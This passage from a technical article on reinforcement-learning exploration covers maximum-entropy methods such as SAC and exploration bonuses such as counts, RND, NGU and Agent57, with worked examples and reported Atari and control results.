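The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Eysenbach and Levine trained two agents to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm, using the same code but temperatures of 0.01 and 0.00001. They then tested the agents with a wall across the usual path. The agent with the higher temperature had learned many routes and often got round the wall, while the other almost always hit it. In another test, they moved the puck partway through the episode, and only the agent with the highest temperature coped with large displacements.

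They also searched for the worst position of the hole in a peg-insertion task. Agents trained with and without entropy both succeeded when the hole moved slightly. Only the agent trained with entropy succeeded when it moved 1.5 or 2 cm, and both failed when it moved farther. In tests that changed the masses of simulated robots, SAC with a high temperature was at least competitive with two methods that train against an adversary. One exception was the hopper, where one of those methods did best at high masses when given larger networks.

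Another experiment tested the agents on the worst-case reward r − log π(a|s), and only the entropy agent did well. This is weak evidence, because the average of that reward is the maximum-entropy objective.

None of these tests shows that the entropy reward is necessary. Yu and colleagues trained SAC and SACLite on a similar navigation task and added an L-shaped obstacle only in the test. SACLite averaged 9.68 over 500 episodes and SAC 9.46, so keeping the policy random during its updates was enough. The robustness also depends on using the random policy after training, because an agent that always takes the mean action may follow a single route into the wall.

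A designer who knows what might change should still prefer an explicit uncertainty set. Suppose the real accident rate is 10%, so the risky route's mean is 7. The softmax agent trained at 5% still takes that route 62% of the time and averages 7.38. A robust agent trained with rates of up to 10% takes the safe route and gets 8 on every trip. The entropy objective cannot represent the fact that only the risky route's value is uncertain.

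### When precision matters

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence against maximum-entropy training. In its simplest example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

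The correct first action is negative, but at a temperature of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the bad state has a higher soft value (−0.304) than the good state (−0.603). Acting precisely in the good state means using only a tenth of the action range, which lowers entropy by log 10 ≈ 2.3 and raises reward by only 2. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned the correct policy. More data would not help SAC, because it had already found the policy that maximizes its objective. Lowering the temperature below about 0.87 would make the good state more valuable than the bad one, as would removing the entropy reward from the critic.

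Zhang and colleagues also prove that such traps can be added to any task with continuous actions by inserting extra states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad.

They then compared SAC at a temperature of 0.2 with PPO without an entropy term on six control tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making the hopper run. SAC learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor but always failed when it had to control all four rotors separately. Automatic temperature tuning helped on some of the three tasks where SAC had done worse, but SAC still did not outperform PPO on them.

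SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so this comparison alone does not identify the cause. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra critic without entropy on SAC's own data and used its values wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This largely corrected the vehicle's and the quadrotor's behaviour. They don't propose it as a practical method, because comparing the critics across all possible actions is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

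The entropy reward helped in the wall task. The agent earned reward for getting closer to a goal behind the wall, and a single large step could have cleared the obstacle. PPO moved towards the wall, its actions became less random, and it stayed stuck there. SAC kept trying other directions and found the way round. Precision tasks like the first one call for a low temperature or no entropy reward, and it is worth training an agent without the entropy reward for comparison.

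### Why random actions are not enough for exploration

Random actions rarely take an agent far. In Yu and colleagues' chain, an agent choosing actions uniformly at random moves right only 10% of the time and otherwise moves left if it can. It needs about 9,200 steps on average to reach the end, four positions away. A different objective targets this problem directly by rewarding the entropy of the states visited rather than of the actions.

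The softmax probabilities also don't depend on how much the agent knows about each action. Suppose the critic's initial estimate for the untried third route is 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes that route about once in 7,900 trips, and it would take it just as often if it had already tried the route a thousand times and always received 0.

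## Building an exploration bonus

Suppose a task gives a reward only after twenty specific binary choices in a row. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and it learns nothing from the failures. If a wrong choice ends the attempt, an agent that never repeats a mistake needs at most 21 attempts, because there are only twenty mistakes to make. An exploration bonus is meant to produce this more systematic behaviour by paying the agent for reaching what is new. The agent trains on

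r + c × b,

where r is the task reward, b is the bonus and c is its weight.

Much of the evidence comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

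### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has tried an action. Suppose the weighted bonus is 10/√(n + 1), and the agent has taken the safe route 35 times and the risky route 99 times. It has never taken the third route, which has an initial estimate of 0.

| Route | Estimated return | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 10/√36 = 1.67 | 9.67 |
| Risky | 8.5 | 10/√100 = 1 | 9.5 |
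| Third | 0 | 10/√1 = 10 | 10 |

The agent tries the third route and receives a reward of 9. It then takes this route about 220 more times, until its score has dropped to the safe route's 9.67. After that, it returns to the other routes less and less often. The safe route's reward is 1 lower than the third route's, so the agent permanently stops taking it after 99 trips in total, when its bonus has fallen to 1. The limit for the risky route is 399 trips if its estimated mean stays at 8.5. However long training lasts, these extra trips (up to 64 on the safe route and 300 on the risky one) reduce the total return by at most 64 × 1 + 300 × 0.5 = 214.

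The square root matches how uncertainty about an average shrinks as data accumulate. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier proof that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

In tasks with several steps, the bonus goes into the Bellman equation:

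V(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + c/√N(s, a)],

where R̂ is the average reward observed so far and N(s, a) is the visit count. The value of novelty then spreads back to earlier states. With a score of 10 for the untried route, the toll gate from the earlier example is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent may pay the toll just to try something new. Random actions give it no such reason to travel.

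### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Exact counts are useless for video games because the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which they calculate from a density model, a model that gives each possible screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives

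N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If observing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the model had already learned most of what it could from similar screens.

In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew steadily, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, but they were higher for common events than for rare ones.

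The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and about 0.005 after a hundred. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With the bonus, a DQN-style agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 by 100 million frames.

### Prediction error and the curiosity module

Another way to detect novelty is to train a network to predict what will happen next and use its error as the bonus. The error tends to be large where the network has seen little similar data. Predicting every pixel is hard, though, and much of the screen may have nothing to do with the agent. The intrinsic curiosity module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore makes its predictions in learned features:

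1. A feature network turns each observation s into a shorter vector φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′) and predicts which action the agent took in between. Training on this task teaches the feature network to keep what the agent's actions affect.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and the actual φ(s′).

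*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of features and gives the example of a busy city. Passing pedestrians and cars make every view new, even for an agent that stands still, but they do not help to predict its actions. In a test with mazes whose walls changed colour at every step, an agent with learned features explored one branch after another, while an agent with random features just moved back and forth. The inverse model compares only consecutive observations, so it may miss effects that appear several steps after an action.

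Burda and colleagues tested a related bonus, not the curiosity module itself, on Montezuma's Revenge. This bonus also used the error of a forward model, but took its features from an untrained network. The agent's average score was only 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no bonus. This was partly because the agent got stuck on randomness in the game, a problem covered in the next section.

### Random network distillation

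Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, replaces the question of what happens next with one that has a fixed answer. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a vector. The predictor network learns to reproduce that vector from the observations the agent collects. The bonus is the squared error,

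b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor.

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can match it well only on observations similar to its training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. Ordinary gradient training did not make the predictor copy the target everywhere, as a perfect learner might, so its error could still be used to detect novelty.

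The error varies greatly between games and during training, so RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns. It also rescales the observations by subtracting a running mean, dividing by a running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. Rescaling the observations matters more than usual because the target network cannot adapt. If its inputs vary too little, its outputs are almost the same for every screen and carry hardly any information.

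RND trains two separate value estimates, one for task rewards and one for bonuses, and adds them:

V(s) = V_task(s) + V_bonus(s).

The two estimates can be added because a return is a sum of rewards. Keeping them separate lets each kind of reward have its own discount factor and its own rule for the end of a game. Burda and colleagues let the bonus return continue past "game over". Otherwise, an agent that failed a jump towards a secret room would lose all its future bonuses, when it really loses only the time it takes to get back. The task return stops at "game over" because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

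RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one longer run visited all 24 and scored 17,500. Even without task reward, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

Planning over a long period remained difficult. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, so RND finished the level only occasionally.

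### Bonuses for what the agent could still learn

A count bonus can reward variety that teaches the agent nothing. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent gets a larger count bonus by keeping a random display switched on than by making an inspection. Several newer bonuses are designed to measure the agent's ignorance directly.

One method is to train an ensemble, a group of models with different initial weights, and use their disagreement as the bonus. After thousands of trips on the risky route, all the models predict a mean of about 8.5, so the bonus is small even though the result of each trip still varies. For the untried route, they might predict 4, 8 and 12, which have a standard deviation of about 3.3. Burda and colleagues point out that RND's error can be interpreted similarly, with each network output treated as one member of an ensemble.

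Another method is to pay for information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the environment's unknown parameters θ:

IG = H(θ before the observation) − H(θ after it),

where H is entropy. Suppose the agent believes the third route always pays 9 or always pays 5, with equal probability. The first trip settles the matter and has an information gain of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and later trips have none. If the agent already knows that the accident rate on the risky route is 5%, an accident is surprising but has no information gain either.

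The first deep version was VIME (variational information maximising exploration), from 2016. VIME trains a network that keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, and rewards the agent according to how far each transition shifts that distribution, as described in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025). Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain bonuses fade to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment, which leaves only the task reward. Information gain is usually impractical to calculate exactly for large networks, so deep agents have to approximate it. Bellemare and colleagues connect information gain to pseudo-counts by proving that, for a broad class of density models, it is never more than 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count.

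Learning progress is a substitute that takes less computation. It rewards the agent for the fall in a model's prediction error after new data, so an outcome that the model cannot learn to predict soon stops earning a bonus. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent with such a bonus earned meaningful rewards in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while the other methods tested needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores. Because learning about one place can make a model worse at predicting others, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards improvement in the model's total error over everything it has seen, though it was tested in a small grid world.

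### Bonuses that start afresh in each episode

A lifelong bonus disappears once a place is familiar, even if the agent has to pass through it to reach unexplored places. An episodic bonus avoids this because it depends only on visits within the current episode.

Never Give Up (NGU), the agent of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, combines both kinds. During an episode it stores the features of each observation and compares those of every new observation with their nearest neighbours in that memory. The sum of the similarities serves as a count, and the episodic bonus is one divided by the square root of that count. The agent multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on RND's error. A familiar room therefore still gives a bonus on the first visit of each episode, while a room the agent has never seen can give up to five times as much. In Pitfall!, where rewards are even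 rarer than in Montezuma's Revenge, NGU visited 46 rooms per episode on average and crossed 14 of them before its first reward.

Two simpler episodic bonuses are E3B and NovelD, and Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, give formulas for both. E3B pays

b = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), with C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI,

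where the sum covers the earlier observations of the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. In words, the bonus is large when the features point in a direction that the episode has not yet covered. If each position in a maze has its own separate feature, the formula reduces to 1/(n + λ). With λ = 0.1, the first visit to a position pays 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48.

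NovelD pays

b = max(w(s′) − αw(s), 0)

on the first visit to s′ in an episode and nothing on later ones. Here w is RND's error and α a constant. If α is 0.5, a move from a familiar corridor with an error of 1 into a new room with an error of 3 pays 2.5, and the move back into the corridor pays nothing. NovelD thus concentrates its payments where the known area ends, while E3B pays something at every step. Neither has the potential-based form that would leave the best policy unchanged.

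### Agent57 and its family of policies

NGU's episodic bonus never fades, so a policy trained on it would never optimize the task reward alone. NGU therefore trains 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3, and is scored on the policy with weight 0. The other policies keep exploring, and the weight-0 policy gains some of what they learn through shared parameters. In Pong, an agent with a single policy at weight 0.3 scored −9.4, while the agent with all 32 policies scored 19.6.

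Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made two main changes to NGU. The first was to estimate the two kinds of return with separate networks,

Q = Q_task + cⱼ × Q_bonus,

where cⱼ is the bonus weight of policy j. A small test shows why this helps. The agent starts in an empty room with a coin, and touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The policy with weight 0 should go straight to the coin, while the most exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network had trouble representing both as the largest weight increased, but separate networks were much less sensitive to it.

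The second change was to stop giving every policy the same amount of practice. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies, balancing those with high recent task scores, excluding bonuses, against those it has tried less. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, with higher values giving more weight to distant rewards. In several games, Agent57 at first favoured exploratory policies with low discount factors and later moved to less exploratory policies with higher ones.

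Agent57 was the first deep agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, compared with 51 for NGU. It passed the benchmark on the last game, Skiing, only after 78 billion frames. The final scores are somewhat inflated because they are the highest averages reached at any time in training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a successor, MEME, that learns from far less data. After a billion frames on Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 and MEME about 83,700.

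### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

As of 2026, the method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) has the best results on Montezuma's Revenge among methods that use no special knowledge of the game. It explores by running many copies of the game with nearly random actions, without training a policy on a bonus. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the copy with the highest score or, in a tie, the largest RND error. After this search, PPO trains a policy that starts near the end of a successful run, and the starting point gradually moves back to the beginning.

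| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| MEME | 9,429 |
| NGU | 10,400 |
| Go-Explore, version without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 |
| Tree search guided by RND error, then PPO | 196,312 |

Go-Explore is an earlier search method that keeps an archive of places and returns to them. Small differences in the table mean little because RND trained for about 2 billion frames and NGU for 35 billion. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave NGU's base agent a plain RND bonus, it matched NGU's score of 10,400. NGU's advantage was in Pitfall!, where it scored 8,400 and the agent with the RND bonus scored about zero.

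The tree search still depended on novelty and failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error. They argue that earlier methods were inefficient because they repeatedly retrained a policy on a bonus that keeps changing. The tree search needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state, which rules out exploration on a physical robot. Training the final policy also took far more frames than the search.

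### Exploring with a learned model

An agent that learns a model of its environment can look for novelty in simulated experience before it acts. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of models, plan with their average prediction and add their disagreement to the reward as a bonus. They prove that, with a large enough weight on the bonus and under fairly strong assumptions about the environment, the planned return including the bonus is an optimistic estimate of the true return. Following the plan with the highest estimate therefore either earns a high return or produces data that correct the model. In many settings, the average loss per episode relative to the best policy then shrinks towards zero.

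On control tasks with rare rewards, such as Mountain Car, the agent with the bonus succeeded where versions without it failed. With image inputs, the bonus made little difference on most tasks but helped on a few, including the Atari game Venture, where the agent without it scored nothing. It also helped when large actions carried a small penalty, which otherwise led the agent to do very little.

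Sukhija and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled car to park by drifting, in only 20 real trials. The version with the bonus learned the manoeuvre, while the version without it succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the starting position. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) instead builds the optimism into the model by training it to make high-reward transitions more likely in imagined experience.

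### Choosing the settings

The weight c has to be large enough to overcome the agent's current preferences. In the three-route example, the agent would never try the third route if c were 8.5 or less, because the risky route always scores more than that. Doubling c from 10 to 20 would roughly quadruple the number of trips the agent eventually takes on the two worse routes. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten, c would have to be ten times larger.

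Designers usually find c by trial. NGU did best on hard exploration games with a maximum weight of 0.3, and worse with 0.2 or 0.5, but the choice made little difference in games with frequent rewards. The best value can also depend on the network. When Malegaonkar and colleagues increased the weight of E3B tenfold in a maze that requires memory, the success rate rose from 30% to 47.5% with one type of memory network but fell from 17.5% to 13.3% with another. Sukhija and colleagues used an automatic tuning rule for most of their simulated tasks. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) adds its bonus to the task reward with no weight, which is risky unless the two have similar scales. Normalising the bonus, as RND does, makes it easier to reuse one value of c across tasks.

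How quickly the bonus should fade depends on how quickly the policy learns. If it fades too soon, the agent stops seeking out a place before it has learned to use it. If it never fades, it can permanently distort the policy, so the designer needs either a schedule that lowers c or a separate policy with c = 0, as in NGU. Burda and colleagues kept the predictor's training batches the same size when they ran more copies of the game in parallel, so that the bonus would not fade faster. The policy then had more data to learn from while the bonus lasted, and with 1,024 copies the average score reached 10,070.

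Task rewards usually need a higher discount factor than bonuses. A reward 300 steps away keeps only 5% of its value at γ = 0.99 but 74% at γ = 0.999. Raising the task discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved RND's scores, but raising the bonus discount as well made them worse. Bonuses arrive at almost every step, so the agent doesn't have to look as far ahead to learn from them. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms with the higher discount.

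The designer must separately choose whether the bonus return continues past the end of an episode and whether the memory of past visits resets there. In RND, continuing the return led agents to more rooms but gave about the same average score. Continuing it suits a simulator, where failure does little harm, but ending it with the episode is safer for a robot that a fall could damage. Resetting the memory is most useful when every episode has a new layout, because a lifelong record then covers places that the agent will never see again.

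## When exploration bonuses help and when they harm

The agents with the best-known scores on Montezuma's Revenge used different learning algorithms and amounts of training as well as different bonuses, so we can't tell from their scores how much the bonuses contributed. A fair comparison would change only the bonus.

### One agent with different bonuses

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, using Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN. Their version predicts return distributions as C51 does, and more often replays transitions that it predicted badly. They trained it for 200 million frames with each of four bonuses: the curiosity module, RND, and pseudo-counts from two density models, the older CTS and a neural network. They tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

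They also trained two versions without a bonus. One used ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The other used NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights. The scores below come from the fuller version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021).

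| Game | ε-greedy | CTS counts | RND | Curiosity module | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge (hard) | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar (hard) | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture (hard) | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest (easy) | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Asterix (easy) | 17,337 | 14,856 | 18,773 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
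| Space Invaders (easy) | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus beat ε-greedy exploration, but the CTS counts from 2016 did about as well as RND from 2018. On the other six games with rare rewards, the bonuses had no clear advantage over ε-greedy, and on Gravitar they did much worse. These games became known as hard to explore because DQN could not score well on them with ε-greedy exploration, but Rainbow can score well with the same method.

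Exploration bonuses often hurt on easy games. Across all 60 games, RND scored higher than ε-greedy on 25 and lower on 34. Most of these differences were small, but on Chopper Command the score fell from 12,578 to 2,675. Only NoisyNets, which leave the reward unchanged, improved scores fairly consistently.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the bonuses gave little benefit on other games because they had been tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, which needs unusually persistent exploration. They retuned CTS and RND on five other games, mostly easy ones, but the bonuses still gave little benefit outside those games. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

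The study is less conclusive about RND as a complete method because it used only the bonus, without the separate value estimates and other techniques that Burda and colleagues found critical to their agent's score. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that these techniques would also help the other bonuses.

The choice of Rainbow probably matters too. A bonus sends the agent back to a rare event to learn from it, and Rainbow gets some of the same effect by replaying the event many times. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reported that plain DQN learned significantly faster with bonuses than with ε-greedy exploration in tests on 14 Atari games. Bonuses may therefore help less as the rest of the agent improves.

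### Newer comparisons

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) implemented eight bonuses and tested them with PPO. In a maze that stayed the same throughout training, PPO without a bonus never found the goal, and agents with bonuses did much better. With 200 different mazes, PPO alone reached the goal half the time, and adding bonuses did not significantly improve this. In some of these mazes the goal is close to the start, so an agent can find it by chance and learn from that.

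Implementation details can determine whether an exploration bonus works. In one task with a locked door, RND succeeded in 82% of episodes with a newer implementation and in none with an earlier one. It scored zero in Super Mario Bros. without rescaled observations. A bonus's failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind it unless the designer has checked such details.

Whether a bonus helps also depends on the type of observation. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in small grid worlds, agents rewarded using simple state counts explored best when observations had few dimensions, but did much worse with images. A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) introduces RePPO, a variant of PPO that explores without one. In Craftax, a game that requires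 long-term planning, RePPO was competitive with PPO and RND agents that used bonuses.

### Attraction to noise

A bonus based on prediction error relies on the error shrinking as the agent learns. If an outcome is random, some of the error always remains. In the standard example, called the noisy-television problem, a curious agent can stay forever in front of a television showing static because it can never predict the next image.

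The risky route has the same effect. Suppose the bonus is the squared error in predicting each route's return, with a weight of 0.02. The best prediction for the risky route is its mean, 8.5, and the average squared error is then the variance, 42.75. The bonus adds about 0.86 per trip, which raises the total to 9.36. The third route always gives 9 and soon earns no bonus. Because the bonus now rewards variance, it makes the agent risk-seeking, and even an agent that knows all three routes perfectly keeps taking the risky one.

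Something similar happened to the agent that Burda and colleagues trained with a forward model on Montezuma's Revenge. It moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it into the other room.

One remedy is to pay for learning progress, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measures it with two networks. The first predicts the next observation and learns from new data at regular intervals. The second estimates the error that the first would have made before its latest update. The bonus is

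b = g(o, a) − log e,

where e is the first network's current squared error and g(o, a) is the second network's estimate of the logarithm of the earlier error. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is log 4 ≈ 1.39. For static, the error is about the same before and after the update, so the average bonus is close to zero. One drawback of the logarithm is that a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001 also pays 1.39, though the agent has learned almost nothing useful.

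The 2025 experiments tested this bonus with noise that the agent itself could trigger. In a version of Mountain Car, one control setting froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of positions and speeds that each agent visited during training.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
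| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least, but without noise it ranked only fifth of seven methods. With noise, its lead over the ensemble is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. The last row shows the limits of inverse-model features, which should ignore whatever the agent can't influence. Here the noise reveals which action the agent took, so the features probably retain the noise.

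On three Atari games with similar noise, the learning-progress agent lost less than 5% of its score on two and improved slightly on the third. One competing method lost its entire score on Space Invaders. Two of the games, Space Invaders and Up'n Down, are considered easy exploration games, so these results are better evidence that the agent resists noise than that it can find rare rewards.

*Curiosity-Critic* trains a second network to estimate the prediction error that will remain after learning, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. For example, if a model predicts a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, its best guess is 0.5 and it is always wrong by 0.5. Once the second network has learned this, the bonus is zero. The second network's task is easier than the main model's because it only has to learn how predictable an event is. In a small grid world, it converged well before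 the main model did, which led the agent away from noise early in training.

### An informative action that agents skip

A bonus may reward the wrong thing even without a learning problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) examines a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent initially gives each possibility a probability of one half. Its first action permanently selects one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent chooses and a random colour. The agent already knows how the display works and can hear the alarm in both modes.

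Inspection gives strictly more information than play mode. An agent that inspected could produce a realistic record of play mode by copying the alarm signals and generating the display's output from the known rule. An agent in play mode can't reliably infer the inspection result, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent. In the worst case, the agent can only guess the result and will be wrong half the time.

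Several common rewards nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts.** After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank or silent signal. If the bonus for an observation seen N times before is 1/√(N + 1), 64 identical observations earn about 14.6. If 32 are silent and the other 32 are split equally between two displays, they earn about 23.3.
- **Surprise.** The random colour brings one bit of surprise each time the display changes, and a blank display brings none.
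- **Empowerment.** This rewards the agent for the influence its actions have on later observations. In play mode the agent controls the digit, which is worth one bit, and after inspection it controls nothing.

Information gain does lead to inspection, because the colours reveal nothing about the alarm. Three rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs also lead to inspection, at least when later rewards are discounted. A second test distinguishes these rewards by letting the agent either learn four hidden bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

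| Reward | Inspects the alarm | Learns all four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, surprise or empowerment | no | not tested |
| Information gain | yes | yes |
| Squared change in beliefs (Brier) | yes | yes |
| Absolute change in beliefs | yes | no |
| Change in the square roots of beliefs (Hellinger) | yes | no |

When the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the agent can get more reward by learning information in pieces. The agent begins with a probability of 1/16 for each of the 16 combinations. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the others by 15/16 in total, for a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit always changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three bits in sequence gives a reward of 3, even though two combinations remain possible. Information gain gives a reward of four bits for learning the full combination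 and three for learning only three of its bits.

Without discounting or a time limit, even information gain no longer gives the agent a reason to inspect. An agent that waits long enough becomes almost certain about the alarm anyway, so every policy collects two bits in total. Discounting makes it worthwhile to learn the answer early.

These results concern policies that maximise each reward perfectly and don't predict what happens in training. A learning agent would probably try inspection at some point and could keep the data, even if its final policy never inspected again. Skipping inspection also does no harm if the task reward doesn't depend on the alarm. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) reports that an empowerment bonus sped up learning and improved performance on five sets of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, and did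 no harm on the others.

### What a lasting bonus does to the final policy

An exploration bonus that never decays remains part of the agent's objective. Caron and colleagues point out that adding a weighted bonus is equivalent to maximising the task return subject to a minimum amount of exploration. If the weight is constant, the agent has to keep exploring even when it has nothing left to learn.

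Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards only changes in a fixed score. Suppose a corridor has a score of 1, a room has a score of 3 and there is no discounting. Entering the room adds 2 to the agent's reward and leaving subtracts 2, so the agent gains nothing by walking in and out. If the episode can end in several places, they must all have a score of zero, or the agent may choose where to finish based on their scores. NovelD and E3B don't take this form, so either can change which policy is best.

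Potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as raising or lowering the initial value estimates. If the estimate for the untried third route starts at 12 instead of 0, the agent tries it immediately, and the estimate then falls towards the true value of 9. This encourages exploration without changing the goal. It works less reliably with neural networks, because training on familiar states can also lower the estimates for states the agent has never visited.

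Designers who want a novelty bonus have three main ways to limit its influence on the final policy. One is to reduce its weight over time. Yuan and colleagues use

cₜ = c₀(1 − κ)ᵗ,

where κ is the decay rate. With κ equal to one in a million, the weight halves about every 690,000 steps. The schedule takes no account of what the agent has found, so the bonus may disappear before the agent reaches its first reward.

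Another option, used in NGU, is to train a separate policy on the exploring policies' data without the bonus. Estimating the values of the task reward and the bonus separately is not enough to stop a policy from optimizing the bonus. Separate estimates improved results in the maze experiments of Yuan and colleagues, but the policy still learned from the sum of both advantages.

The third option is to search first and train afterwards. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of places it has reached, counting similar screens as the same place. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point and takes random actions from there. It updates the archive when it finds a new place or a better way to reach a known one. A second phase trains a policy to reproduce the best runs reliably when the game is partly random.

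Go-Explore adds no novelty bonus to the final policy's reward. It also returns the agent directly to stored places, which avoids a common failure of bonuses, where the bonus along a path fades before the agent has explored what lies beyond. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite a Go-Explore score of 400,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 5,000 for the best bonuses in their own tests. The method needs either a simulator that can restore earlier states or a policy that can return to them.

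### When the task reward is enough

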